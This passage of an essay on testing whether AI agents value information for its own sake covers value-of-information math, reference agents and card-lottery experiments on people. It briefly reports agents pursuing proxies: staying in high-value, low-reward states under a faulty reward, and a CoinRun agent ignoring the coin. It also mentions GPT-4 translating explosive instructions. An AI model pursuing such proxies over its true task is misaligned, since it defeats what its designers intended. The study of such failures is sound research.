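# How to test whether an AI agent values information for its own sake or for its use

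## The question and the four explanations a test must separate

Reinforcement learning trains an artificial agent by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a numerical reward from its environment, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward in future. Agents trained this way often learn to gather information: they look around a maze before choosing a corridor, query a database, or ask a user a question. Task reward alone can produce this behavior, because an agent that knows more usually chooses better. The agent may gather information only as far as it expects the information to improve later decisions and so raise its reward, which is instrumental valuation. Or it may have come to value information for its own sake, which is terminal valuation. The two look much the same in ordinary use, so an experimenter has to find cases where they would lead the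 agent to behave differently.

Suppose an agent has made its only choice in a task and cannot change it. Before the result comes in, the experimenter offers to reveal a fact about the task if the agent gives up a small part of its reward. The fact cannot raise the reward, because the agent has no decisions left to make. The agent accepts anyway, as people often do in similar experiments.

Four explanations fit an agent's choice to give up reward for useless information. The most obvious is terminal valuation, in which the agent knows the information is useless but values it for its own sake.

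Instrumental valuation is still possible here, because the experimenter may have overlooked a use for the fact. For example, a fact about this trial may help the agent estimate how such trials usually turn out, and so choose better in the next one. The agent would then be right to treat the fact as useful.

An agent with a mistaken expectation of use wants information only as a way to get reward, but it wrongly believes that this piece may help, perhaps because every piece did in training.

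An agent that asks out of habit need not expect anything from asking. During training, it was regularly rewarded for asking after some cue (a button, a prompt, a closed door), and the cue now triggers asking regardless of the result.

Any of the four explanations could account for the purchase, but they differ in what would make the agent stop buying. For instance, better evidence that the information has no use would stop an agent that mistakenly believes it does, while an agent that values information for its own sake would be as willing to pay as before. Words like "wants" and "believes" describe here how an agent's choices change when prices, rewards and evidence change, and imply nothing about whether the agent has experiences.

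### Which agents, and what counts as a use

The reward in question is extrinsic, meaning that it is given for performing the task and includes no bonus for novelty, curiosity or information. If a designer adds such a bonus, we learn little by finding that the agent values information, because the designer trained it to do so.

Whether a fact has a use also depends on the agent's policy, the rule by which it picks actions. A policy without memory responds only to what it observes now, so it can't use a fact that disappears from view before the choice, whereas a policy with memory can. In meta-reinforcement learning, the designer trains an agent with memory across many related tasks, so that it can learn to use the early trials of a new task to gather information and the later trials to act on it. Almost any fact about the current task might be useful to such an agent later, which makes it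 hard to construct useless information.

Language-model agents are a further case, because they first learn to predict human text and so are not trained only on task reward. They act through messages and software tools, and the conversation so far serves as most of their memory. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that chooses at each turn between clarifying, by asking the user a question, and committing, by taking its final action. Human text is full of questions, some of them idle, so a language model may have habits of asking that did not come from task reward.

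### What a piece of information is worth

Decision theorists have a standard measure of usefulness, the value of information (VoI). It is the expected reward when deciding with the information, minus the expected reward when deciding without it, before the agent pays any price:

VoI = E_o[max_a E(U | a, o)] − max_a E(U | a)

Here *a* is an action, *o* is what the agent observes, and *U* is the reward. The first term is the expected reward if the agent sees *o* and then picks the best action, averaged over all possible observations. The second term is the highest expected reward the agent can get by choosing without seeing *o*.

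For an ideal decision-maker who gets the information free, VoI is never negative. The usual citation is a 1967 note by the statistician I. J. Good, but *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) credits L. J. Savage with the same result in 1954. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) finds forerunners in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* gives a short proof. The two terms differ only in the order of two operations, averaging over observations and picking the best action. An agent that can pick a different action for each observation can also pick the same one every time, so it can never do worse than an agent that must pick one action in advance. The two terms are equal when one action is best whatever the observation, or when the agent already knows what it will observe.

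*Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) adopts a definition from earlier work, in which one experiment is more informative than another if, in every decision problem, it allows every level of expected loss that the other allows. Any experiment is more informative, in this sense, than one that reveals nothing, which is Good's conclusion reached another way. In a particular decision problem, however, a far more informative source may be worth no more than a poor one.

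Skyrms lists several conditions for the theorem, and they matter for trained agents. Getting the information must not change the thing it is about, as it does when a man checks that a match is dry by lighting it. The decision-maker must also be certain that it will revise its beliefs correctly and then choose the best action given those beliefs. (The theorem also fails in evidential decision theory, where an act can count as evidence about what someone has already predicted, but the tests here involve no predictor.) A neural network may well violate the condition about beliefs and choices, because it can misread a message or be distracted by it and earn less reward with the information than without it. So an experimenter should calculate what the information would be worth to an ideal agent and also measure what it is worth to this one, by comparing its reward with and without the fact.

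*On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* distinguishes the increase in expected utility that information brings from the highest price a decision-maker should pay for it. The two can differ when the decision-maker cares about risk. For an agent that maximises expected reward and pays in reward, they are equal, so VoI is the most it should pay.

How much the agent learns is a separate quantity, usually measured as information gain, the reduction in uncertainty from an observation, in bits. Seeing the result of a fair coin toss provides one bit. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, based such a measure on Claude Shannon's theory of communication and applied it to designing experiments whose purpose is to learn about the world rather than to reach a decision. A scientist with that purpose values information terminally in the sense used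 here, and doing so is not irrational.

### Two boxes

For example, suppose a prize of 10 is in one of two boxes, the left with probability 0.7 and the right with probability 0.3. The agent opens one box and keeps what it finds. Without knowing where the prize is, it should open the left box, for an expected reward of 0.7 × 10 = 7. If it learns where the prize is before choosing, it always earns 10. The VoI is therefore 10 − 7 = 3, while the information gain is −0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3, or about 0.88 bits.

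Now lock the choice on the left box. The agent earns 10 with probability 0.7 and nothing otherwise, whether or not it knows which is coming. The fact still carries 0.88 bits, but its VoI is 0. It has become decision-irrelevant information. Other small changes to the task also move one quantity without moving the other in step:

| Version of the task | VoI | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
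| Free choice, prize on the left with probability 0.7 | 3 | 0.88 |
| Same, but the prize is 100 | 30 | 0.88 |
| Free choice, probability 0.5 | 5 | 1.00 |
| Free choice, probability 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.29 |
| Free choice, probability 0.7, a hint that is right 60% of the time | 0 | 0.02 |
| Choice locked on the left, probability 0.7 | 0 | 0.88 |

The agent is still free to choose a box after seeing the hint. If the hint points right, the probability that the prize is on the left drops from 0.7 to about 0.61, but left is still the better bet. The agent therefore opens the left box whichever way the hint points, so the hint is worth nothing.

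In *Prospective Interpretation Risk*, Yang, Deen and colleagues (2026) find the same gap in language-model agents. They study one model sending instructions to another without knowing which kind of model will read them. The sender can first make a query to find out. A query can identify the reader very well and still be worthless if the best wording is the same for every likely reader. They also prove that the amount a query reveals about the reader limits how much the query can be worth. A query must therefore provide some information to be valuable, but no amount of information guarantees that it will be. In their experiment, choosing queries by decision value reduced misinterpretation only slightly, from 3.84% to 3.79%.

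Dong and colleagues found larger effects. Their agent estimates the VoI of each candidate question, subtracts a penalty for bothering the user, and asks only if the result is positive. In a version of Twenty Questions with mixed stakes, identifying an animal earned 1 and diagnosing a disease earned 10. With a penalty of 0.01 per question, the rule scored 14.14, against 11.49 for the best-tuned version of a rival rule that keeps asking until the model reports enough confidence. Across all their tasks and penalties, it matched or beat the best-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. This is good evidence that VoI is a workable guide for a language model, but because the researchers imposed the calculation from outside, it is not evidence that a language model follows VoI unprompted.

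An agent that follows the rival rule, asking until it is sure whatever the stakes, will gather a lot of useless information, and an observer could easily mistake this for valuing information for its own sake.

### Writing the terminal case down

A simple way to describe an agent that values information both for its use and for itself is to say that it buys when

VoI + λ × bits > price

λ (lambda) is how much reward the agent will give up for one bit of information, beyond what it expects to gain from using that bit. An agent with λ = 0 values information only for its use. An agent with λ = 0.5 will give up as much as 0.44 reward to learn where the prize is when its choice is locked, and as much as 3.44 when its choice is free.

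Suppose that in training the choice was always free and the fact always cost 1. Agents with λ = 0 and λ = 0.5 would both buy the fact every time, open the right box and earn the same reward, so the reward would not push the training algorithm towards either one. This seems to me the main reason why knowing that an agent was trained only on task reward cannot settle the question by itself.

An agent with a mistaken expectation of use applies the formula using its own estimate of VoI instead of the true value. If it believes there is a one in ten chance that the lock will fail and leave it free to choose, it values the fact at 0.3. Buying at a price of 0.25 would then be equally good evidence of that belief and of a λ of 0.3. A habitual asker does not weigh these terms and may buy whether the price is 0.25 or 5.

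An agent might also value something other than bits for its own sake, such as good news, hearing sooner, only one subject, or the exchange of question and answer. Suppose the agent's choice is locked on the left box. The location of the prize carries 0.47 bits whether the left box has a 0.9 or a 0.1 chance of holding it, but an agent that likes good news would pay more to learn the location in the first case. Fitting λ to its purchases would give a muddled number and would not reveal its preference for good news.

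### Reasons show up under intervention

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a general method for finding out why an agent acts. On this account, an agent acts in order to bring about an outcome if a different action would be just as good for the agent when guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants so that they grow, and she would stop if they were certain to grow anyway.

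In the two-box test, the alternative action is declining to buy. If the agent is guaranteed the prize whether or not it buys, an instrumental buyer that understands the guarantee stops paying, while a terminal buyer continues. If the agent is shown the prize's location for free, the terminal buyer has no reason to pay either. An agent that still pays appears to be acting out of habit.

Ward and colleagues apply the idea to CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the right-hand end of the level. Other researchers had trained an agent on this layout and then put the coin directly in front of it. The agent ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. Getting the coin had therefore not been a sufficient reason for running right, but nobody could have known this from the agent's behavior during training. Agents trained with coins in many different places did go for the coin.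 Information and reward can likewise coincide throughout training.

Behaviour reliably reveals an agent's reasons only if the agent responds optimally to each intervention and changes course only when it strictly gains by doing so. In an example from Ward and colleagues, GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, but refused once the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the behavioural test implies that the model had translated the text in order to teach the user. A more natural guess is that the added sentence made the request look more dangerous. An intervention on information can mislead in the same way if it changes more for the agent than the experimenter intended.

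### When a means becomes an end

An agent with a small taste for information might seem harmless, since information is usually useful. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how badly that kind of reasoning can fail. They consider a reward function that people have specified slightly wrongly, so that it pays for useful steps as well as for the goal. Write r for the true reward of a state and V* for its value, meaning the reward above the long-run average that an optimal agent can expect from there onwards. A faulty reward function r̂ confuses the two to degree β if, apart from shifting and rescaling,

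r̂ = (1 − β) r + β V*

with β above 0 and at most 1. At β = 1 the agent receives reward purely for being in promising positions.

Their example has three states. In the common state the reward is 0, and an agent trying to leave succeeds at each step only with a small probability ε. It then reaches an intermediate state with reward −1, where it can stay or move on. Moving on takes it to the goal, which has a large reward M, and then back to the common state. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves on earns about 0.97 per step in the long run. Suppose a faulty reward function assigns a reward of 5 to the intermediate state and is correct everywhere else. Under this function, moving on earns about 1.03 per step and staying earns 5. The agent therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst that any policy can achieve. Marklund and colleagues prove that however small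 the degree of confusion, a large enough M and a small enough ε produce the same result.

The problem arises because the agent cannot often visit the states with high reward, but can visit some states with high value and poor reward as often as it likes. The paper describes the same pattern in an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent had to climb a ladder on the way to a key. Its learned reward function rewarded promising positions, so the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

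Consulting a source of information can have this profile. It takes a little reward, leads towards more, and can often be repeated at will. But the theorem is about an agent that perfectly optimises a faulty reward function. When an agent is trained on task reward, the reward function is correct, and the doubt is about what the training has made the agent pursue. Marklund and colleagues show how much reward could be lost if an agent came to treat information as an end, but not that such training has this effect. In the two-box task the loss is modest, since an agent with λ = 0.5 gives up at most 0.44 more reward per trial than the information is worth for the task. But if the same agent can always exchange 0.4 reward for a new, useless one-bit fact, it will keep doing so for as long as it has reward to give up.

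## Preparing the agents: training history and agents with known motives

To interpret an agent's purchase of useless information, an experimenter has to know which offers the agent received in training. If the agent could always choose between the boxes in the two-box task during training, and the fact always cost 1, all four explanations predict the same purchases. Their predictions differ only when the experimenter changes something that stayed fixed in training, such as whether the choice is locked.

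Suppose the designer had instead locked the choice in a fifth of the training trials and still sold the fact, for 0.25. An agent with λ = 0.5 would buy it every time, which would lower its reward by 0.05 per trial on average, so training would tend to remove its taste for information. Training would also tend to remove a habit of asking, which lowers reward by the same amount, and a belief that the lock might fail. The trained agent would refuse useless offers, but its refusal would show only that it had learned to avoid purchases that lowered its reward. It might still have developed a taste for information if useless purchases had not lowered its reward in training.

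An experimenter who wants to know both whether a taste for information arises and whether it survives correction therefore needs two groups of agents. The first group never meets a useless offer in training, and the second meets many and loses reward for accepting them. Agents in the first group may not understand a lock, because they have never seen one. Including locked trials in which no information is offered partly fixes this, because the agents can learn what a lock does without losing reward on useless information.

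A few offers of useless information may or may not be enough to change what an agent learns, depending on how often the training algorithm returns to them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) varies the share of training levels in which the true goal and a proxy for it call for different behavior. When this share was small, agents trained on a random draw of levels often learned the proxy. Other agents trained on levels that an adversary picked for high regret, the gap between the reward the agent earned and the most it could have earned. In a game called Cheese in the Corner, all the adversarial methods produced agents that pursued the true goal when only 1% of the underlying levels separated it from the proxy. The experimenter should therefore record how often the agent trained on each kind of offer, as well as which kinds were available.

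### When task reward alone produces exploration

Information is worth gathering only if the agent can use it later. Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying*, start from the premise that exploration is useful only because similar states recur, and that without such retries a greedy policy is optimal. They train agents to maximise the best return from several tries, and the agents explore without an exploration bonus. However, this objective gives an agent a reason to vary its actions that maximising ordinary expected reward does not. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 1, and another gives 3 a fifth of the time and otherwise nothing. The first is better for a single try, but trying each once gives a best result of 1.4 on average, compared with 1 for trying the safe action twice.

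Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, use only plain reward and ask what else an agent needs to explore. They propose three conditions: tasks that repeat, so that early discoveries stay useful; a memory that carries those discoveries forward; and a training signal that credits an action with rewards that arrive much later.

Their agent is Llama 3.2 3B, a language model with about three billion parameters. They fine-tuned it with deep Q-learning, in which a network learns to estimate the value of each available action and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. The training data came from random actions generated in advance. The first task was a three-armed bandit, a choice between three levers that each pay out with a fixed but unknown probability. After every episode, the payout probabilities had a 1/n chance of changing, so each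 set lasted n episodes on average. In the second task, Frozen Lake, the agent crossed a small grid with holes in it and earned 1/t for reaching the goal in t steps. The researchers rescaled all scores so that random play earns 0 and an agent that already knows the answer earns 1.

Both repetition and memory turned out to matter a great deal:

| Setting | Bandit score | Frozen Lake score |
|---|---|---|
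| Mean block length 30 | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| Mean block length 10 | 0.509 | 0.441 |
| Mean block length 3 | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| Mean block length 1 | 0.043 | −0.050 |
| Memory of 256 tokens | 0.792 | 0.120 |
| Memory of 128 tokens | 0.574 | 0.047 |
| Memory of 64 tokens | 0.547 | −0.001 |
| Memory of 32 tokens | −0.052 | not reported |

The first four rows use a memory of 1,024 tokens (the small units of text a language model reads), and the last four use a mean block length of 30. The bandit agent did no better than chance, within the margin of error, with either 32 tokens of memory or a block length of 1. Frozen Lake needed far more memory because each episode takes up more tokens. At a block length of 30, the bandit agent beat Thompson sampling, a standard exploration method, which scored 0.614.

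In the third condition, Rentschler and Roberts set the episode discount to zero, so that training credited each action only with reward from the current episode. A lever pull no longer earned credit for teaching the agent something useful for the next episode. Surprisingly, the bandit agent still explored about as well as before. In Frozen Lake the score fell from 0.670 to 0.408, which is still well above chance.

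Their explanation draws on Thompson sampling, which keeps a range of plausible payouts for each lever, draws one value at random from each range, and pulls the lever with the highest draw. A little-known lever has a wide range, so it sometimes gets the highest draw. An ordinary network should settle on the average payout, but a transformer's estimates can vary erratically with the details of its context. If they vary more when the agent has less information, choosing the lever with the highest estimate will imitate Thompson sampling. As evidence, the researchers ran many trials with the same payout probabilities but different random histories in the agent's memory. The agent's choices differed widely between trials at first and became more alike as it gained experience.

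This is consistent with their account but doesn't confirm it, since a deterministic rule would also choose differently after different histories. Rentschler and Roberts call the mechanism empirical and not theoretically established. If they are right, though, the agent explores without valuing information for its own sake or for its use. Its estimates vary by chance while it has little information, and it learns something as a result.

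### Why a good score does not reveal the motive

Rentschler and Roberts measured exploration by total reward, reasoning that an agent that never explores will stay with whatever it finds first. Total reward is a sensible measure of how well an agent explores, but it is weak evidence of why, because an agent that slightly values information for its own sake could try the same levers and earn almost the same reward. Every pull in the bandit also yields both a payout and information about the lever, which a test of motive has to separate.

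A separate action for requesting information distinguishes agents that may pull the levers in much the same way for different reasons. Suppose the agent can give up a small reward to see one lever's payout probability, but only after its last pull of the episode, and the levers will stay the same in the next episode. An agent that values information for later use should make this trade, while one that explores only because its estimates fluctuate has no reason to.

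Measures of exploratory behavior are not much better guides to motive than reward is. In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) trained agents in Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft, with 13 agents for each kind of reward. One group received extrinsic reward suited to the game, another a novelty reward called NovelD, and the third a reward called APT for visiting a wide variety of states. The first two groups showed comparable variety in the states they visited and comparable influence over what happened next. The APT agents scored lower than both on variety, so picking the highest variety scores would not have identified the agents rewarded for variety. The NovelD agents did score higher on a measure of information gain, so such measures have some value.

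### Agents with known motives

Before testing an agent whose motive is unknown, the experimenter should therefore try the test on reference agents, which are built to have a known motive. Each of the four explanations should have at least one reference agent.

The first agent trains on extrinsic reward alone, with offers of information that vary widely in price and usefulness, including some that are useless but still have a price. It should buy when VoI exceeds the price and otherwise refuse. Because knowing the agent's training reward does not guarantee that we know its motive, it is worth also writing a short program that calculates VoI and follows this rule exactly. If the program fails the test, the test design is faulty. If the program passes and the trained network fails, the network may have misunderstood the offer, or it may have kept a preference for information itself that training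 did not remove.

The second reference agent receives the same task reward plus a bonus of λ for every bit it learns. *Towards Information-Seeking Agents* (Bachman, Sordoni and Trischler, 2016) offers a model for this. Its agents uncovered small patches of an image to answer a question about it, such as whether the person shown was wearing a hat. On top of the task reward, each look earned a bonus equal to the improvement in the agent's predictions of the whole image. These bonuses add up to the total improvement, so an agent gains nothing by splitting one useful look into several.

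In the two-box task, the same kind of bonus depends on what the agent finds. The agent gains 0.51 bits on learning that the prize is on the left and 1.74 bits on learning that it is on the right, for an expected gain of 0.88 bits. With λ = 0.5 and a locked choice, a good test should find that the agent will pay at most about 0.44. Testing a few agents with smaller bonuses would show the weakest taste for information that the test can detect.

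Agents that read their own past rewards, as Rentschler and Roberts's agent does, need some care. Such an agent may notice and stop buying information if the bonus disappears during the test, but if the bonus continues, the agent is still earning reward for information. The experimenter should run both versions, because an unknown agent trained on task reward will also see no bonus.

Habit is the easiest motive to script. The third agent asks whenever a certain button lights up, whatever the price. Real habits are probably less rigid, so a second version might ask only 80% of the time, or stop asking when the price is high.

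The fourth agent follows the VoI rule but starts with the false belief that the lock fails one time in ten, which makes the fact worth 0.3 to it in a locked trial. The designer must also choose how firmly it holds this belief. If it starts as though it had seen 10 failures in 100 trials, 21 further trials without a failure will bring its valuation below 0.25. If it starts as though it had seen 1,000 failures in 10,000 trials, the same change takes more than 2,000 trials. In a test of ordinary length, a firmly held false belief therefore looks the same as valuing information for its own sake. A network with frozen weights and no memory between trials cannot correct its belief, however long the test runs.

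With λ = 0.5 for the second agent and the weaker version of the false belief for the fourth, the four should respond to the two-box task as follows:

| Reference agent | Free choice, price 1 | Locked, price 0.25 | Locked, price 1 | Locked, price 0.25, after 100 locked trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrinsic reward only | buys | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| Information bonus | buys | buys | refuses | buys |
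| Asks on a cue | buys | buys | buys | buys |
| False belief about the lock | buys | buys | refuses | refuses |

The first column is the training situation described earlier, in which all four agents behave the same way. A single useless offer at 0.25 identifies only the first agent, and separating the other three requires a higher price and a longer run of trials. A test that cannot tell these agents apart should not be used on an unknown agent. Passing this check is a minimum, since the unknown agent may have a mixture of motives or a motive that nobody built into a reference agent. The comparison is also fairer if the trained reference agents share the unknown agent's architecture, memory and way of receiving offers, because a scripted agent makes none of a network's mistakes and can make a test look better at telling agents apart than it is.

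### Choosing the training conditions

Training should cover a range of prices and usefulness. If the fact is always worth 3 and always costs 1, the agent can learn to buy it every time without comparing the two. Prices should therefore run from zero to well above the VoI. Information gain and VoI should also vary separately, or the agent may learn to treat bits as a sign of usefulness. For example, suppose the fact is which of two boxes holds a prize. The VoI is 1 if the prize is 2 and equally likely to be in either box, and it is also 1 if the prize is 20 and is in the left box with probability 0.95. But the fact carries 1 bit in the first case and only 0.29 bits in the second.

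A wide range of prices only weakly discourages a taste for information. Suppose the price in the usual free choice, where the VoI is 3, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 5. An agent with λ = 0.5 buys too much only when the price is between 3 and 3.44, which happens in about 9% of trials, and it loses 0.22 on average in those trials. Its average loss over all trials is 0.019 per trial, compared with the 7.9 that a perfect agent earns. Halving λ cuts the loss to a quarter. A noisy training run could easily fail to correct such a small loss. The agent loses much more on useless offers at low prices, which is why the decision to include them matters so much.

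The experimenter next has to keep some prices out of training. If the agent trained at prices of 0, 1, 2 and 4, the test can use 0.5, 1.5 and 3. It makes sense to test useful information at the new prices first, because an agent that buys sensibly there has probably learned what a price means. If it behaves erratically, its response to useless information will be hard to interpret. Prices above the highest one in training need a separate check, since a network can respond correctly to prices between those it trained on and still respond wrongly to higher ones.

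The third choice is the agent's memory. The agent must remember the answer long enough to use it, and the results from Frozen Lake show that a memory ample for one task can be badly inadequate for another. But if the memory spans several trials, the agent has a practical reason to collect facts that look useless in the current trial, since they may help in a later one. For a first test, it is cleanest to give the agent a new, independent problem in every trial, with a memory that lasts the whole trial and is then wiped. The agent should train under the same arrangement, because an agent trained on long blocks of trials may treat every test trial as the start of a block and buy information for later trials that never come.

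The final choice is how many agents to train from different random starting points, or seeds. Testing one network many times is no substitute for training more agents, because all the tests share a single training history. If 13 agents, the number in each of Lidayan and colleagues' groups, all showed no taste for information, a taste could still arise in up to about 21% of training runs, at the usual 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 agents, all showing no taste for information. Training that many is feasible in the two-box task but infeasible for a large language model, so negative results from a few large models deserve less weight.

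### Search agents and their rewards

Language models that search the web are an option for anyone who would rather test an existing agent than train one, but their training is seldom as simple as it looks. In *InfoAgent*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 14 billion parameters to search and browse. Their main version received a purely extrinsic reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. But the model had first learned to imitate 14,000 worked examples from OpenAI's o3 model, and imitation alone strongly affected how much it searched. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, a model that imitated only examples with ten or more tool calls made 37.1 calls per question, against 8.8 for one that imitated shorter examples. The first ran out of room in its context on 80% of questions and the second on 5%. The first was also more accurate, at 7.1% against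 2.8%, so its extra searching was of some use. Still, the difference in searching arose before either model had received any task reward.

Zhang and colleagues also trained variants with a recall bonus, which rewarded a failed attempt according to the share of the relevant people, places and other entities it had retrieved. The bonus had a weight of 0.5 or 0.9, so a failure always earned less than a correct answer. At a weight of 0.9, the reward in training was about 0.2 higher, but accuracy did not improve. The BrowseComp score was 15.3% with no bonus, 15.1% at a weight of 0.5 and 14.5% at 0.9. The variants with the bonus are not extrinsic-only agents, and if one of them gave up reward for useless facts, the bonus would be an obvious possible cause. But the three versions differ in little except the bonus and perform about equally well, so they would make good reference agents for tests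 on language models.

Training in this field often rewards agents directly for obtaining information. *WebLeaper* (2025) rewards an agent for finding more of the required entities and fewer irrelevant ones. *Agentic Conversational Search with Contextualized Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a reward for search results that contain the true answer. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) describes a reward for a good search even when the agent then answers wrongly. *YIELD* (2026) rewards an interviewing agent for each new entity that the other person mentions.

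Each of these could encourage a different taste, such as one for relevant facts or one for anything new. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) also lists rewards for retrying a search and for making extra search calls. These reward searching itself, so they seem likely to produce a habit of searching. Another reward on its list shrinks as the agent retrieves more, which would work against all of these tendencies. An experimenter can therefore infer almost nothing about an agent's reward from the name "search agent".

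### What remains from earlier training

Even if the final stage of training used only task reward, an earlier stage may still affect the agent's preferences. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained twelve agents to find an object in a maze, each agent on one object with a particular colour and shape. They then trained eight copies of each agent a second time, each copy on a different object, which produced 96 more agents. For eight of the 96, the second object was the same as the first. They put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, for 276 different pairs. The choices were fairly consistent. A single score per object, fitted to some of the pairs, predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the clear-cut pairs left out of the fitting.

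The agents kept the preferences they learned in the first stage after training on the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, and now also preferred crosses. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued that feature more, and the new feature less, than they otherwise would have.

Brown and Young explain this with a simple model in which each feature has a value, and training raises the combined value of the goal's features until it reaches a fixed level. If an old feature already supplies much of that value, the new one gains little. Training on the second goal barely changes the values of features absent from it. The full model predicted the preferred object correctly 88% of the time, compared with 77% for a version that ignored the first stage. Ignoring only the order of the stages made hardly any difference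 overall, although order mattered for some pairs of goals with a shared feature.

An agent might likewise acquire a taste for information while information was always useful, and keep it through a second stage that offered none. But the maze experiments concerned shapes and colours, with one network design and one seed per agent. Each maze in the second stage also held only one object, the current goal, so the 96 agents never lost reward by pursuing an old goal instead. The results therefore do not show whether a taste for information would survive a second stage with offers of useless information that reduced the agent's reward when accepted. An experimenter could test this by training one group first on information that is always useful and then on a mixture that includes such offers, and comparing it with a group trained on the mixture from the start.

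## Offering information that cannot change the decision

An agent that values information correctly, and only for its use, should never pay for a fact it cannot use. The most direct test is to offer it such a fact at a price:

1. Remove the use. Either lock the agent's choice before making the offer, or design the task so that one action is best whatever the fact turns out to be.
2. Offer a true signal about the outcome, which arrives before the outcome does.
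3. Set a price in task reward. It should be small compared with the prize, but larger than the errors the agent normally makes when it compares rewards.
4. Add a second signal that looks as complex and lasts as long, but has no connection with the outcome.
5. Keep the odds, the prize and the waiting time the same whichever signal the agent takes.

Both methods in the first step bring the VoI to zero. Once its choice is locked, the agent has nothing left to decide. If one action is always best, however, the agent still has to choose after seeing the signal and may think the signal matters. People respond very differently to the two methods, so it is worth running both.

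### Paying to see five cards

Bennett, Bode and colleagues (2016), in *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, ran a test of this kind on people. In each trial, the participant had an even chance of winning 20 cents or nothing. Participants knew that the computer had fixed the result in advance. They chose one of two card sets, then watched five cards from it turn over, one every three seconds, while they waited for the result. In the informative set, mostly black cards meant a win and mostly red cards meant a loss. In the other set, the colours were random and unrelated to the result. The wait lasted 18 seconds with either set.

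The informative set cost 0, 1, 3 or 5 cents, and the random set was always free. Participants paid the price only if they won, so a losing trial paid nothing with either set. Bennett and colleagues chose this rule because of loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, which might have led people who valued the information to avoid a charge on losing trials. The rule also halves the average price, so a nominal 5 cents costs 2.5 cents, a quarter of the lottery's 10-cent average value.

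A flat charge is simpler for an artificial agent that maximises expected reward, because the agent should have no special aversion to losses. But charging only on wins is safer if a flat charge would push the agent's reward below anything it received in training.

In the first experiment, 40 participants each completed 112 trials. They chose the informative set on 43.95% of trials and gave up 2.87% of the available winnings. Always choosing it would have cost them 11.25%. They chose it less often as the price rose, but even at 5 cents the rate was significantly above zero. A second experiment, with 40 new participants, varied how fast the cards turned. The results were similar: participants chose the informative set on 42.89% of trials and gave up 2.75% of winnings. They chose it somewhat more often when the cards turned faster, but price had a much larger effect.

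The random set controls for the possibility that people simply enjoy watching cards. Five random colours are equally hard to predict in either set, so an agent that likes unpredictable observations has no reason to pay for the informative set. Participants might still have ignored the random cards, which would have made that set duller. To discourage this, Bennett and colleagues replaced a card with a white X on about a tenth of trials and fined anyone who failed to press a key in time. Participants caught about 97% of the Xs, with no significant difference between the sets.

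### Two models of the same purchases

Bennett and colleagues fitted two models to each person's choices. Both treat the cards seen so far as a state *s*, and both calculate the value of a state from the states that can follow it. In the first, the Expected Value of Information model, only money counts:

V(s) = max_a Σ P(s′ | s, a) [R + V(s′)]

Here *s′* is the next state and *R* is any money received in moving to it. Under this model, the random set is worth 10 cents, and the informative set is worth 10 cents minus half its nominal price. A person who follows the model has no preference between the two sets when the information is free and prefers the random set at any price above zero.

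The second, the Uncertainty Penalty model, reduces the value of each state according to how uncertain the result still is:

V(s) = max_a Σ P(s′ | s, a) [R + V(s′) e^(−k H(s′))]

H is the remaining uncertainty about winning, in bits, and k is how strongly the person dislikes uncertainty. When k = 0, the two models are identical.

With random cards, the uncertainty stays at one bit until the result appears. With informative cards, it falls on average to 0.90 bits after the first card, 0.77 after the second, 0.61 after the third, 0.38 after the fourth and zero after the fifth. At k = 0.05, the penalties cut the value of the random set by about 22% and the informative set by about 12%. A person with this k would be willing to give up about 2.2 cents of a 20-cent win to see the informative cards.

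The penalty model fitted 37 of the 40 participants better, even after a correction for its extra parameter. It also fitted better overall when Bennett and colleagues left out the trials with free information.

This is strong evidence against the first model, but weaker evidence for an aversion to uncertainty in particular. Bennett and colleagues point out that a bonus for gaining information would predict the same choices. They also didn't test a model of a person who buys from habit, or of one who wrongly expects the cards to help, and either model might have fitted well.

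Varying the prize would help separate some of these explanations. The penalty multiplies the expected winnings. Doubling the prize therefore doubles what a person with a given k will pay, while an agent that values information at λ per bit would pay the same amount.

### Checking that the information is worthless

Before offering the information, the experimenter should find the best policy with the signal and the best policy without it, and confirm that the two earn the same expected reward. This is easy to check in the card task, where the lottery pays 20 cents half the time. The signal tells the participant whether the 20 cents are coming but doesn't change the odds, so the average is 10 cents with or without it.

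The calculation is more instructive when the agent still has a choice. Eliaz and Schotter (2010), in *Paying for confidence*, hid $20 in one of two boxes, A or B. A computer first picked one of two urns with equal probability and then drew a ball from it marked with the letter of the winning box. For a fee, participants could learn which urn the computer had picked before they chose a box. Suppose every ball in the first urn says A, and 60 of the 100 balls in the second do:

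| What the participant knows | Best box | Chance of winning | Expected prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the urn | A | 0.8 | $16 |
| First urn | A | 1.0 | $20 |
| Second urn | A | 0.6 | $12 |

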